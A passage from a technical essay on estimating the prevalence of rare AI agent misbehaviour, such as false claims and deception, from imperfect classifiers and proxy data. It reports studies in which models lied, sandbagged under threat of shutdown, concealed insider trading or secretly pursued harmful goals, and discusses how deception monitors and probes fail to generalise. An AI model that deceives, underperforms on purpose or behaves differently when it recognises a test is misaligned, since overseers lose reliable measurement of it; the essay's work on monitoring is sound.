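In the second row, the classifier flags three more negatives per thousand. This could happen if real users gave the agent longer or messier tasks than the proxy set contained. The bias is 0.995 × 0.003 / 0.79, or 0.38 percentage points. In the third row, the classifier catches only half of the false claims in deployment because they are subtler than the induced ones. The bias is 0.005 × (−0.30) / 0.79, or −0.19 percentage points.

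When both errors are present, they partly cancel, so the estimate is closer to the truth than with the FPR error alone. If the deployment FPR were about 0.0115 instead of 0.013, they would cancel completely and the estimate would be 0.50%, even though the classifier missed half of the positives.

Correcting only one of the two errors can make the estimate worse. Suppose both errors are present and the developer discovers that the real TPR is 0.50. Using that TPR with the proxy FPR raises the estimate from 0.69% to 1.1%. Correcting only the FPR lowers it to 0.31%, which is as far below the true rate as 0.69% was above it.

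As with random error, the FPR matters most when the behaviour is rare. An FPR error of 0.08 percentage points moves the estimate by 0.1 points, as much as a TPR error of 16 points.

### Template fits and the highest scores

A template fit has a bias of the same form, spread over the bins. For each bin b, let e1_b be the deployment share of positives minus the proxy share, and e0_b the corresponding difference for negatives. For small errors, the bias is approximately

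Σ w_b × [π × e1_b + (1 − π) × e0_b],

where w_b is the weight that the fit gives the bin. For a likelihood fit, w_b is (p1_b − p0_b) / m_b divided by the sum of (p1_b − p0_b)² / m_b over all the bins, with m_b the share of deployment scores the model expects in the bin. The adjusted count follows the same formula, with a weight of 1 / (TPR − FPR) for every flagged bin and zero for the others.

The shares in a template sum to one, so an excess in one bin comes with a deficit elsewhere, and only differences between the weights matter. The differences from bin 1 are the figures given earlier for moving a single run. In the adjusted count they are 1.27 for both bins 3 and 4, but in the template fit they are 0.36 for bin 3 and 1.79 for bin 4.

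When a behaviour is rare, nearly all transcripts are negatives, so m_b is close to p0_b in most bins and a bin's weight depends mainly on the ratio p1_b / p0_b. The fit therefore gives the most weight to the bin with the fewest proxy negatives. This weighting is best if chance is the only source of error.

The same choice can bias the estimate when the proxy set does not match real use. The developer has seen only ten negatives in bin 4, the top bin, and knows little about what else might land there. If real use includes a kind of honest report that looks very suspicious but never occurred in the proxy set, those reports will land in bin 4, and the fit will count almost all of them as false claims.

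The table below compares the estimates the two methods would give with unlimited data under several mismatches. The true prevalence is always 0.5%.

| Difference in deployment | Adjusted count | Template fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 negatives move from bin 1 to bin 3 | 0.88% | 0.62% |
| 3 in 1,000 negatives move from bin 1 to bin 4 | 0.88% | 1.00% |
| 1 in 1,000 negatives moves from bin 3 to bin 4 | 0.50% | 0.63% |
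| Positives are 20%, 30%, 25% and 25% in bins 1 to 4 | 0.31% | 0.27% |

The adjusted count gives the same answer in the first two rows because it ignores how high the flagged negatives score. The fit does better if they score moderately high and worse if they score very high. In the third row, the FPR at the threshold is unchanged, so the adjusted count is exactly right, while the fit overestimates prevalence by a quarter. A developer who distrusts the top of the negatives' template could merge bins 3 and 4, which would increase random error but make the fit less sensitive to this kind of mismatch.

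Barlow and Beeston's method lets the template contents vary, but this offers little protection against a mismatch. The method allows only for chance differences between samples, and that allowance shrinks as the proxy set grows. With a million proxy negatives, it would treat the templates as nearly exact even if they came from the wrong kind of transcript.

### A narrow interval around the wrong value

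In large samples, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, while the bias stays the same. The table shows the adjusted count when the deployment FPR is 0.013 and the developer enlarges all three samples (deployment runs, proxy negatives and proxy positives) by the same factor.

| Amount of data | Standard error, in points | Typical 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
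| One tenth | 0.43 | 0.04% to 1.72% | 86% |
| As in the example | 0.14 | 0.61% to 1.14% | 21% |
| Ten times | 0.04 | 0.79% to 0.96% | Almost 0% |

The smallest study has the best coverage, because its interval is wide enough to include the true value despite the bias. The largest study's interval is less than 0.2 points wide, so it would look the most convincing in a report, but it almost never includes the true value. Moving from the middle row to the last reduces the typical total error, from bias and chance combined, only from 0.40 to 0.38 points. By then, the developer would probably learn more from checking a few hundred flagged runs by hand than from scoring another million.

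### Comparing two months or two models

Developers often care more about whether a behaviour is becoming rarer than about its exact rate. A bias that is the same in two periods may cancel when they compare the estimates, but this depends on which of the classifier's error rates is wrong and how they make the comparison.

If the deployment TPR and FPR are the same in both months, even though both differ from the proxy values, the change in the estimate is

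(π2 − π1) × (deployment TPR − deployment FPR) / (proxy TPR − proxy FPR),

where π1 and π2 are the true prevalences. Suppose the true rate in the example halves from 0.50% to 0.25%:

| Error in both months | First estimate | Second estimate | Difference, in points | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 0.25% | −0.25 | 50% |
| Deployment FPR is 0.013 | 0.88% | 0.63% | −0.25 | 72% |
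| Deployment TPR is 0.50 | 0.31% | 0.16% | −0.16 | 50% |

An error in the FPR shifts both estimates by almost the same amount, so it nearly cancels in their difference but distorts their ratio. An error in the TPR multiplies both estimates by the same factor, so it cancels in the ratio but not in the difference. A developer who doubts only the FPR can therefore report the difference ("false claims fell by a quarter of a percentage point"), and one who doubts only the TPR can report the ratio ("false claims fell by half").

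Neither comparison is reliable if the error changes between the two periods. If a model update makes honest reports wordier and raises the FPR from 0.010 to 0.013, the estimate rises from 0.50% to 0.88% even though the agent makes false claims just as often. If training against false claims makes the remaining ones harder to recognise, so that the TPR falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the estimate falls from 0.50% to 0.31%. This looks like an improvement of almost 40%, although the true rate has not changed. The risk is greater when comparing different models than when comparing two months of the same model, because models differ in how they write.

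The bias is more likely to cancel out in an A/B experiment, in which a company randomly gives two groups of users different versions of a product. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model estimated the prevalence of a category at 3.83% in the control group and 3.67% in the treatment group. The 95% intervals overlapped, and the p-value was about 0.31. The researchers also used a surrogate model with fixed calibration, which could estimate both groups' prevalence every day without new labels. A sign test on the daily differences gave a p-value below 0.001.

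With the calibration held fixed, errors common to both groups mostly cancel in the daily differences. But the sign test shows only that the scores differed consistently. A new version of the product that changed the wording of the content but not the prevalence could produce the same result. To guard against false positives, the researchers also applied the daily method to an experiment in which they expected no change. That check cannot rule out a change in wording caused by this treatment.

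### Experiments with product reviews

González and colleagues tested six estimators on Amazon reviews of books and electronics, introducing several kinds of difference between the training and test data. They counted reviews with four or five stars as positive and dropped three-star reviews in most experiments. They trained each estimator on 5,000 reviews, generally tested it on samples of 500, and always used logistic regression as the classifier.

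When only the prevalence changed, the corrected methods did well. With a difference of 50 percentage points between training and test data, the raw count and the average probability were off by about 16 or 17 points on average. The adjusted count was off by about 9, and the corrected average probability, DyS and EM by 3 or 4. The adjusted count failed worst when training prevalence was 2% or 98%, which left few examples for measuring one of the error rates. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, the TPR and FPR differed by less than 0.05.

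The researchers then changed the mix of products. The table shows average absolute errors, in percentage points, for estimators trained on data with 50% positives.

| Training and test products | Test prevalence | Raw count | Adjusted count | Average probability | Corrected average probability | DyS | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Same mix | 75% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
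| Electronics, then books | 50% | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Electronics, then books | 25% | 2.9 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| Electronics, then books | 75% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 23.6 |

EM had the smallest error when only prevalence changed, but the largest, at 20 points, when only the products changed. The average probability did best in that second case, as theory predicts for covariate shift, but lost its advantage when prevalence changed as well. The raw count's error of 2.9 points in the fourth row is probably accidental, as in the running example. The raw count usually overestimates when prevalence falls, and this seems to have offset the effect of the unfamiliar products.

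Switching completely from electronics to books is an extreme test. When the mix changed less and prevalence also changed, EM and the corrected average probability usually remained the best methods. For example, when the share of books rose by 50 percentage points and prevalence rose from 50% to 75%, EM's error was 3.1 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the raw count.

In a further experiment, González and colleagues changed only the makeup of the positives, by varying the number of positive book reviews while keeping the proportions among all the other groups fixed. They compare this to counting plankton by broad category when a single species within the category multiplies. A similar case is an AI agent that starts making one kind of false claim more often while other kinds stay at the same level. The corrected methods all became less accurate because their TPR came from a different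 mixture of positives.

The raw count and the average probability became more accurate because the mismatch happened to offset their usual errors. These methods tended to overestimate prevalence when it fell, but the remaining positives were mostly electronics reviews, which the classifier recognised less well. It missed more of them, which brought the estimate down towards the true value. When prevalence rose, the additional positives were book reviews, which the classifier recognised easily, and this reduced the usual underestimate.

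The researchers also changed the definition of "positive" by varying the number of stars a review needed. Every method got worse as the training and test definitions moved apart. In one setting, though, prevalence rose from 50% to 75% and the average probability underestimated it by about 15 points. Training on a looser definition of "positive" than the test used made the classifier flag more reviews, which reduced this error. González and colleagues warn against crediting the method for such a result. An AI developer could see the same effect if the people who labelled the proxy data counted vague claims as false and the auditors did not.

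None of the six methods was reliable under every kind of change, and González and colleagues say there is no general way to identify which kind has occurred in a real application. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) likewise makes the choice of technique depend on verifying assumptions about how the two datasets are related. The experiments used prevalences between 25% and 75% whenever the product mix changed, so the methods' errors don't transfer directly to a behaviour that occurs 0.5% of the time. The ranking of the methods may not transfer either, because the scores of negative examples matter far more at such a low rate.

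### Multicalibration

A calibration curve can shift when the mix of inputs changes, even if each kind of input is as likely to be positive as before. Wu and Resnick point out that two kinds of input may get the same score but have different chances of being positive, so the curve depends on how common each kind is.

Suppose that 70% of the runs in bin 4 come from short tasks and 30% from long ones. Of the short-task runs, 90% contain a false claim, compared with 30% of the long-task runs, so the curve gives 72% for the whole bin. The next month, users bring more long tasks and the proportions reverse. The true share of positives in the bin falls to 48%. If the bin again holds 350 runs, the old curve gives 252 positives instead of the true 168, which raises the estimated prevalence by about 0.08 percentage points.

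Multicalibration removes this error by requiring the probabilities to be right within each group as well as overall. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the idea to language models that compare pairs of answers. It defines a residual as the true label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability, and requires the residuals in every group to average zero at each level of confidence. A multicalibrated classifier would give 90% to the short-task runs in bin 4 and 30% to the long-task ones, and the average of its probabilities would be right for any mixture of the two.

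The reason is a short calculation. Let w(x) be how common inputs of type x are in deployment relative to the calibration data. If the chance that each type is positive has not changed, then

average residual in deployment = average of w(x) × residual in the calibration data.

In the example, w is 0.43 for short-task runs and 2.33 for long-task runs. The residuals average zero within each group, so weighting each group by its w leaves the deployment average at zero. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) uses the ratio w in a theorem on how multicalibration carries over under covariate shift. The developer doesn't need to know w in advance, so one classifier can serve for many future months. The paper also cites earlier work in which multicalibrated predictors matched, and often beat, the standard method of estimating w and reweighting the data.

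*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to prevalence. It shows that correcting for known error rates fails under covariate shift, because those rates depend on the mix of inputs. It also shows that multicalibration is sufficient for an unbiased estimate. In the paper's simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the bias of a multicalibrated estimator stayed near zero.

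They also tried multicalibration on two real problems: estimating employment rates across US states from the American Community Survey, and classifying political texts from four countries with a language model. It substantially reduced the bias in both. Employment is common, however, so the first result is little evidence of how well the method works for behaviours that occur once in 200 runs.

The guarantee covers only the differences that the calibration data represent. Linder and colleagues advise covering the main features on which target populations may differ. If the developer calibrates by task length but the real change is in programming language, the estimate can still be biased. A type of task missing from the calibration data is a harder problem, because those data cannot show how often it leads to a false claim. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language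 models as judges, lists the same two requirements for reweighting under covariate shift: the chance that a given input is positive must stay the same, and the labelled data must cover the inputs found in the target data.

Finer groups make the first requirement more plausible. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), which considers properties such as safety violations and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), notes that if every distinct input formed its own group, a multicalibrated predictor would have to give the true probability for each one. But each group needs enough labels, and the five or so positives among a thousand random runs would be split across all the groups and score levels.

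Multicalibration also does not correct for label shift. If an update doubled the rate of false claims on short and long tasks alike, the calibrated probabilities would be too low in both groups, and their average would reflect only part of the increase. The developer would then need fresh labels or an estimator that assumes stable score distributions. The induced false claims in the running example cannot replace labels from real use, because the developer chose how many positives to put in each group.

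## How proxy data for AI behaviour differ from deployment

The direction of the bias is often easier to predict than its size. If proxy positives are easier to recognise than real ones, the measured TPR is too high and the estimate comes out too low. If proxy negatives look more innocent than real ones, the measured FPR is too low and the estimate comes out too high. Harder positives and more suspicious negatives have the opposite effects. These are the common differences between proxy data and real use:

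| Feature of the proxy data | Template distorted | Estimate tends to be |
|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves on instruction | Positives | Too low, if instructed cases are blatant |
| Another model writes the transcripts | Both | Too low or too high |
| Some kinds of the behaviour are missing | Positives | Too low |
| Language models play the users | Both | Too high, if real conversations are messier |
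| The model recognises the setting as a test | Positives | Too low or too high |
| Honest but suspicious-looking transcripts are missing | Negatives | Too high |
| Some "positives" are really negatives | Positives | Too high |
| Some "negatives" are really positives | Negatives | Too low |

For a rare behaviour, distortions of the negatives' template are usually the more dangerous.

### What a ranking score leaves out

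Most experiments on these differences report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, preferred AUROC to accuracy because it does not depend on a threshold. A detector can rank transcripts well and still have low accuracy if its threshold is poorly chosen.

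The adjusted count uses a fixed threshold, so its bias depends on how the TPR and FPR at that threshold change between proxy data and deployment. Suppose the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the AUROC on proxy data is 0.95, and the developer sets the threshold so that the FPR is 1%. The TPR is then 50%. The table shows what the adjusted count would estimate if the true prevalence were 0.5% and the deployment scores differed from the proxy scores in various ways.

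| Difference in deployment | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.50% |
| Positives score lower | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.010 | 0.06% |
| Negatives score higher | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.205 | 40% |
| Both score higher by the same amount | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.034 | 5.5% |

The AUROC falls to 0.72 in both middle cases, but one estimate is about a ninth of the true rate and the other is 80 times too high. In the last row, the AUROC does not change, but the estimate is still eleven times too high. A fall in AUROC therefore shows that something has changed, but it does not show the direction or size of the bias.

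Some researchers also report the TPR at an FPR of 1%, which is more informative when a behaviour is rare. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences. The best design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development sets, but at an FPR of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. But researchers normally choose the threshold that gives an FPR of 1% on the test data itself. A developer has to use a threshold chosen on proxy data, and its FPR in deployment may be quite different.

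### Misbehaviour on instruction

The simplest way to get proxy positives is to tell a model to misbehave. A model told to lie has little need to disguise its lies, so a classifier may catch a larger share of them than of spontaneous lies.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie. Its average AUROC was 0.99 when the model was given instructions to lie that were not in the detector's training data. The AUROC fell to 0.76 in 52 role-playing scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but did not instruct it to. The subject matter also changed, so the missing instruction may explain only part of the fall.

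Later probes lost much less performance on data unlike their training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built two training sets, one from contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one from simple role-play. The probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on more realistic scenarios, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests.

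They also reported that, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. If a developer assumed a true positive rate (TPR) of 97% and the true figure were anywhere in this range, the estimate of how often deception occurs would be off by only about 2% of its value. But these deceptive responses also came from staged scenarios, so the result does not establish the TPR for deception in ordinary use.

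In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied how monitors chosen using synthetic transcripts perform on agent runs in working software environments. They generated 1,000 transcripts with each of two methods, half of them showing an agent secretly pursuing a harmful goal. On each set, they tried 15 prompts with three language models and selected the best combination as a monitor. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 runs in which agents used real tools inside sandboxes (isolated computer environments).

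The measure was a partial AUROC, restricted to FPRs below 20% and scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0.1 is chance. The two selected monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the sandbox runs. A monitor tuned on 1,000 other sandbox runs scored 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.83. Synthetic data were therefore good enough for choosing a monitor. Measuring its error rates is harder, because two monitors' TPRs can both fall while their ranking stays the same.

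The agents in the sandbox positives were also acting on instructions, which the researchers removed from the transcripts before running the monitor. They excluded runs in which the agent failed to complete its harmful task, about 49% of the runs with such a task. Failed attempts could be easier to recognise than successful ones, or harder if the agent gave up early. If an auditor counts failed attempts as positives, a TPR measured only on successes could be too high or too low.

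### Text from another model, and missing kinds of behaviour

Many proxy transcripts are off-policy, meaning that a different model or a person wrote them. They can share phrases that real transcripts lack. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for examples, it relied too heavily on particular words to signal high or low stakes, so they had to generate situations first and then vary the tone, length, language and style of the requests. If such telltale phrases remain in the positives, the proxy TPR is too high and the estimate too low. Unusually bland proxy negatives make the proxy FPR too low, which makes the estimate too high.

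Hopkins and colleagues tested whether earlier lie detectors had failed on new material because of off-policy text, meaning text that the models being studied had not written themselves. They collected lies that the models had produced in 12 settings that put pressure on them, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise lies. They used half the types of lie for training and held out the other half for testing. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types, but it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, so using the models' own text did not fix the failure on new material.

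Detection depended more on whether the training and test lies had a similar form than on whether both were dishonest. A detector trained on models denying that they could handle ASCII text did well on models hiding their skill at chess, since both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on other types of lie barely detected sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Training on more types of lie did not improve detection of types absent from the training data.

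Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how this kind of transfer depends on the behaviour. The probes were trained to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and failures to follow the user's instructions. Each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. Failures to follow instructions, for example, included unjustified refusals, embellishment, and answers that contradicted a source the user had supplied. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others, first with conversations written by language models and then with samples from existing datasets (called "real" in the paper).

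| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, generated | AUROC on other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For following instructions, a probe trained on one kind of real conversation did little better than chance on the others. For all three concepts, transfer was worse among real conversations than among generated ones, so a developer who checks transfer only on generated data may be too optimistic. The real sets for the last two concepts were small (290 and 404 conversations), which may account for part of the difference. Deception is defined by intent rather than surface form, and Checkervarty also cites an earlier finding that the way researchers generate training data matters most for such behaviours.

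Omitting a kind of behaviour from the proxy set lowers the estimate if the classifier detects that kind less often than the kinds in the set. Suppose half of the real false claims in the running example are of a kind that the developer never induced, and the classifier detects 20% of these instead of 80%. The deployment TPR is then 0.50, which lowers the adjusted count to 0.31%, as in the previous section. A larger proxy set would help only if it included examples of the missing kind.

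### Simulated users

Developers often have another language model play the user in conversations with a model. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 such simulators with real users in the WildChat collection of conversations. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations, extracted what each user had wanted, and had every simulator pursue the same goals. A language model then described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, responded and gave background. The researchers converted these descriptions into lists of numbers (embeddings) and grouped similar ones into 500 clusters.

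A simple linear classifier distinguished real from simulated users with an accuracy between 90.92% and 99.63%, depending on the simulator. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, measured how differently the two groups were spread over the clusters. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general-purpose model closest to real users, it was 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. For two sets of real users with similar goals, it was only 0.028 and 0.020. Mixing conversations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence only to 0.226 and 0.459.

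When simulating users on coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely wrote the terse, commanding messages that many real users send, and it added greetings and enthusiastic thanks that they seldom write. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found similar differences when it compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start and pushed back less when an interaction went wrong.

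The effect on a prevalence estimate depends on what the classifier responds to. A deception classifier that ignored the user's messages might score simulated and real conversations the same, even if another program could identify every simulated user. But an honest agent working for a terse or irritated user may have to guess what the user wants, correct itself and defend its work, all of which could look suspicious to the classifier. If simulated users are less often terse or irritated than real ones, the FPR measured on simulated conversations would be too low and the prevalence estimate too high.

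Simulation can also change which failures occur. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and with simulated users. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulation underestimated success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users also produced different patterns of failure, which could change the classifier's true positive rate (TPR) and so bias an adjusted count, whereas a different number of failures alone would not. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so the mismatch may be larger for some groups of users.

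### Staged settings

In one setting that Hopkins and colleagues used, a chess program's instructions included a threat of permanent shutdown if its rating exceeded 1200. The program lied by deliberately playing a weak move and then defending it as its best. The honest version of the instructions contained no threat, so a detector could separate the two cases from the threat alone, without learning anything about lying. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that their detectors learned surface features of this sort. Deployment contains few such threats, so if a detector relied on them, the TPR from the staged cases would be too high and the estimated frequency of lying would be too low.

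A model may also recognise a setting as a test, and OpenAI has measured how often its own models do so. This recognition can bias the adjusted count if it changes what the misbehaviour looks like, but not if it only makes misbehaviour less frequent. A model that treats the test as a game might lie more openly than it would in real use, which would make the estimated TPR too high. If it expects close scrutiny, it might hide its lies better, which would make the estimate too low.

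### Honest transcripts that look suspicious

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that their probe sometimes fires when deception is merely the topic of a conversation. Their false positive rate of 1% is for chats unrelated to deception. Deployment traffic also includes conversations with people who are writing crime novels, studying fraud or asking whether an email is a scam, and the false positive rate for these conversations could be much higher.

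A small group of such transcripts can cause a large bias. If 2% of the honest runs in the running example looked suspicious, and the classifier flagged 16% of those instead of 1%, the overall FPR would rise from 1.0% to 1.3%. This is the same error that raised the estimate to 0.88% in the previous section.

Researchers often remove difficult cases to make their labels more reliable. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, then discarded those with ratings from 4 to 7 or with low confidence from both the training and evaluation data. This is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but error rates measured on clear cases are too low for ordinary traffic. The TPR is probably too high, which lowers the estimated frequency of the behaviour, and the FPR is probably too low, which raises it. When the behaviour is rare, the effect of the FPR will usually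 be larger.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) takes more care with negatives, the harmless examples. Its probes are meant to detect cyberattacks, and the researchers measured false alarms on harmless prompts separately from misses on real attacks. Some of the harmless prompts came from user traffic with personal information removed. From this traffic, the researchers put only non-coding prompts in the validation set and only coding prompts in the test set, so they tested the probes on harmless material that more closely resembles an attack. One set contained prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far longer than anything in the training data.

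A developer can also use proxy negatives that are too difficult. Honest responses to prompts chosen to provoke misbehaviour may look more suspicious than ordinary honest responses. If they do, a set of proxy negatives made up only of these responses makes the measured FPR too high and the estimated frequency of the behaviour too low, possibly below zero.

### Labels that do not match the behaviour

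Proxy labels often record how someone produced a transcript rather than what it contains. Hopkins and colleagues originally labelled a response as a sycophantic lie if the model changed its answer towards the user's opinion. But models sometimes change their answers at random, and some of these changes are towards the user's opinion. GPT-5 changed about 25% of the labels when it reviewed candidate lies with full information about each case. For "self-sycophancy", in which a model judges a statement differently because it appears to be its own, it changed 46%. GPT-5 was also an imperfect reference, agreeing with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of the examples in each category, with ten or fewer examples per category.

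Labelling mistakes in the two classes push the estimate in opposite directions. If a quarter of the proxy positives in the running example were actually ordinary negatives, the measured TPR would fall from 0.80 to about 0.60, and the estimate would rise from 0.50% to 0.67%. If one in a thousand proxy negatives were a mislabelled positive, the measured FPR would rise from 1.00% to 1.08%, and the estimate would fall to 0.40%. A developer with limited time should therefore check the flagged negatives first, since a mislabelled positive among them distorts the estimate most.

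These calculations assume that mislabelled transcripts are typical of their true class. In practice they are often borderline cases, and the label may reflect a different definition rather than a mistake. Hopkins and colleagues instructed their judge not to count an unsupported claim as a lie unless the evidence contradicted it. Yang and colleagues, in their study of coding agents, counted unsupported claims as unfaithful. A classifier calibrated on the first kind of label cannot give the prevalence under the second definition, even if every label is correct.

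### One judge's error rates for several models

An auditor comparing many models can save labels by measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every model, as the audit of authoritarian leanings did for its 17 models. This treats transcripts from one model as proxy data for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the practice on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A positive here is a correct response.

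Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's responses to a third of the questions and used those rates to correct both models' scores on the rest. For comparison, he also corrected each model's score using the judges' error rates on that model's own responses. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared error rates | Separate error rates |
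|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

Gemma 3 was the better model in biology, but the shared correction made it look far worse, and the 95% intervals excluded zero for both judges. Mistral Large approved 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and it approved 61% of Qwen's incorrect responses and 65% of Gemma 3's. With these rates, the bias formula for the adjusted count gives a bias of about −46 points for Gemma 3. Gemma 3's corrected accuracy was 24%, compared with a true accuracy of 77%.

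Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval for Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points. On Gemma 3's biology answers, the judge's true and false positive rates differed by only 0.09. The correction divides by this difference, so it multiplied chance errors by about eleven. When a judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, no choice of error rates can make the comparison reliable.

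Fiedler recommends measuring this gap for each model and reporting the difference between the models' gaps with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, as it did in biology, the auditor should not share error rates across models. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing them. In mathematics, both intervals included zero, but the shared correction made a near-tie look like a clear win for Qwen.

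Correct answers were common in this experiment, so most of the bias in biology came from the difference in TPR. With the same error rates for a behaviour whose prevalence was 0.5%, the difference in TPR would lower the estimate by about 0.3 percentage points, while the difference in FPR would raise it by about 12. Fiedler's sample was too small to show that the FPRs really differed. In the running example, an FPR of 1.3% for one agent and 1.0% for another would make the first look much worse even if the true rates were equal. With about 10,000 labelled honest runs from each agent, that difference would be only two standard errors.

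## Labelling a sample of deployment transcripts

A developer can avoid relying on proxy data by drawing deployment transcripts at random and having people label them. If the labels are right, the share of positives in the sample equals the prevalence on average, regardless of the classifier's scores. This method is expensive because almost all the transcripts people label are negatives.

### What random labels cost

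In the running example, 1,000 random runs contain about five false claims on average. The standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.005 × 0.995 / 1,000), or 0.22 percentage points. If the developer finds five, the 95% interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%. About one sample of this size in 150 contains no false claims. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 20,000 labels.

Even so, about 2,800 random labels give the same standard error (0.134 points) as the adjusted count with 11,000 proxy transcripts, and they have no bias from mismatch. However, a developer can reuse proxy transcripts every month if the score distributions stay the same, while random labels measure only the period they came from.

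### Adding the classifier's flags

The developer also has a classifier verdict on every run, and can combine these verdicts with the labels. The flag rate over all runs is biased, but the labelled sample shows by how much. Counting a positive label or a flag as 1 and its absence as 0, this gives

estimate = flag rate over all runs + average of (label − flag) in the labelled sample.

The second term is on average π minus the flag rate, so the flag rates cancel and leave π, whatever the classifier's error rates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a general method, PPI, that also works for medians and regression coefficients. For a simple average, PPI is the "difference estimator" of survey sampling. The basic form of PPI requires the labelled and unlabelled data to come from the same distribution, and the classifier to have been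 trained on other data.

With bins 3 and 4 flagged, the flag rate is 1.395%. A labelled sample of 1,000 contains on average one missed positive and about ten false alarms, so the correction is 0.1% − 0.995%, and the estimate is 0.5%. Its variance is

variance of flags / N + variance of (label − flag) / n,

where N is the number of runs and n the number of labels. Here that is 0.0138/100,000 + 0.0109/1,000, which gives a standard error of 0.33 points. This is worse than ignoring the classifier. The plain estimate depends on how many of about five expected positives land in the sample, while PPI depends on how many of about eleven expected classifier mistakes do. Raw flags reduce the error only if more than about half of them are correct. In the example 29% are. If the developer flags only bin 4, 71% are correct and the standard error is 0.19 points.

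A tuned version, PPI++, lets the developer choose how much weight to give the flags:

estimate = share of positives in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate over all runs − flag rate in the labelled sample).

If the sample happens to contain a higher share of flagged transcripts than the month as a whole, it probably also contains too high a share of positives, and the formula lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the flags, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. The best value is roughly the covariance of labels and flags divided by the variance of the flags. In the example this is about 0.28, and the standard error is 0.20 points. Using the flags therefore reduces the standard error about as much as labelling 290 more transcripts would.

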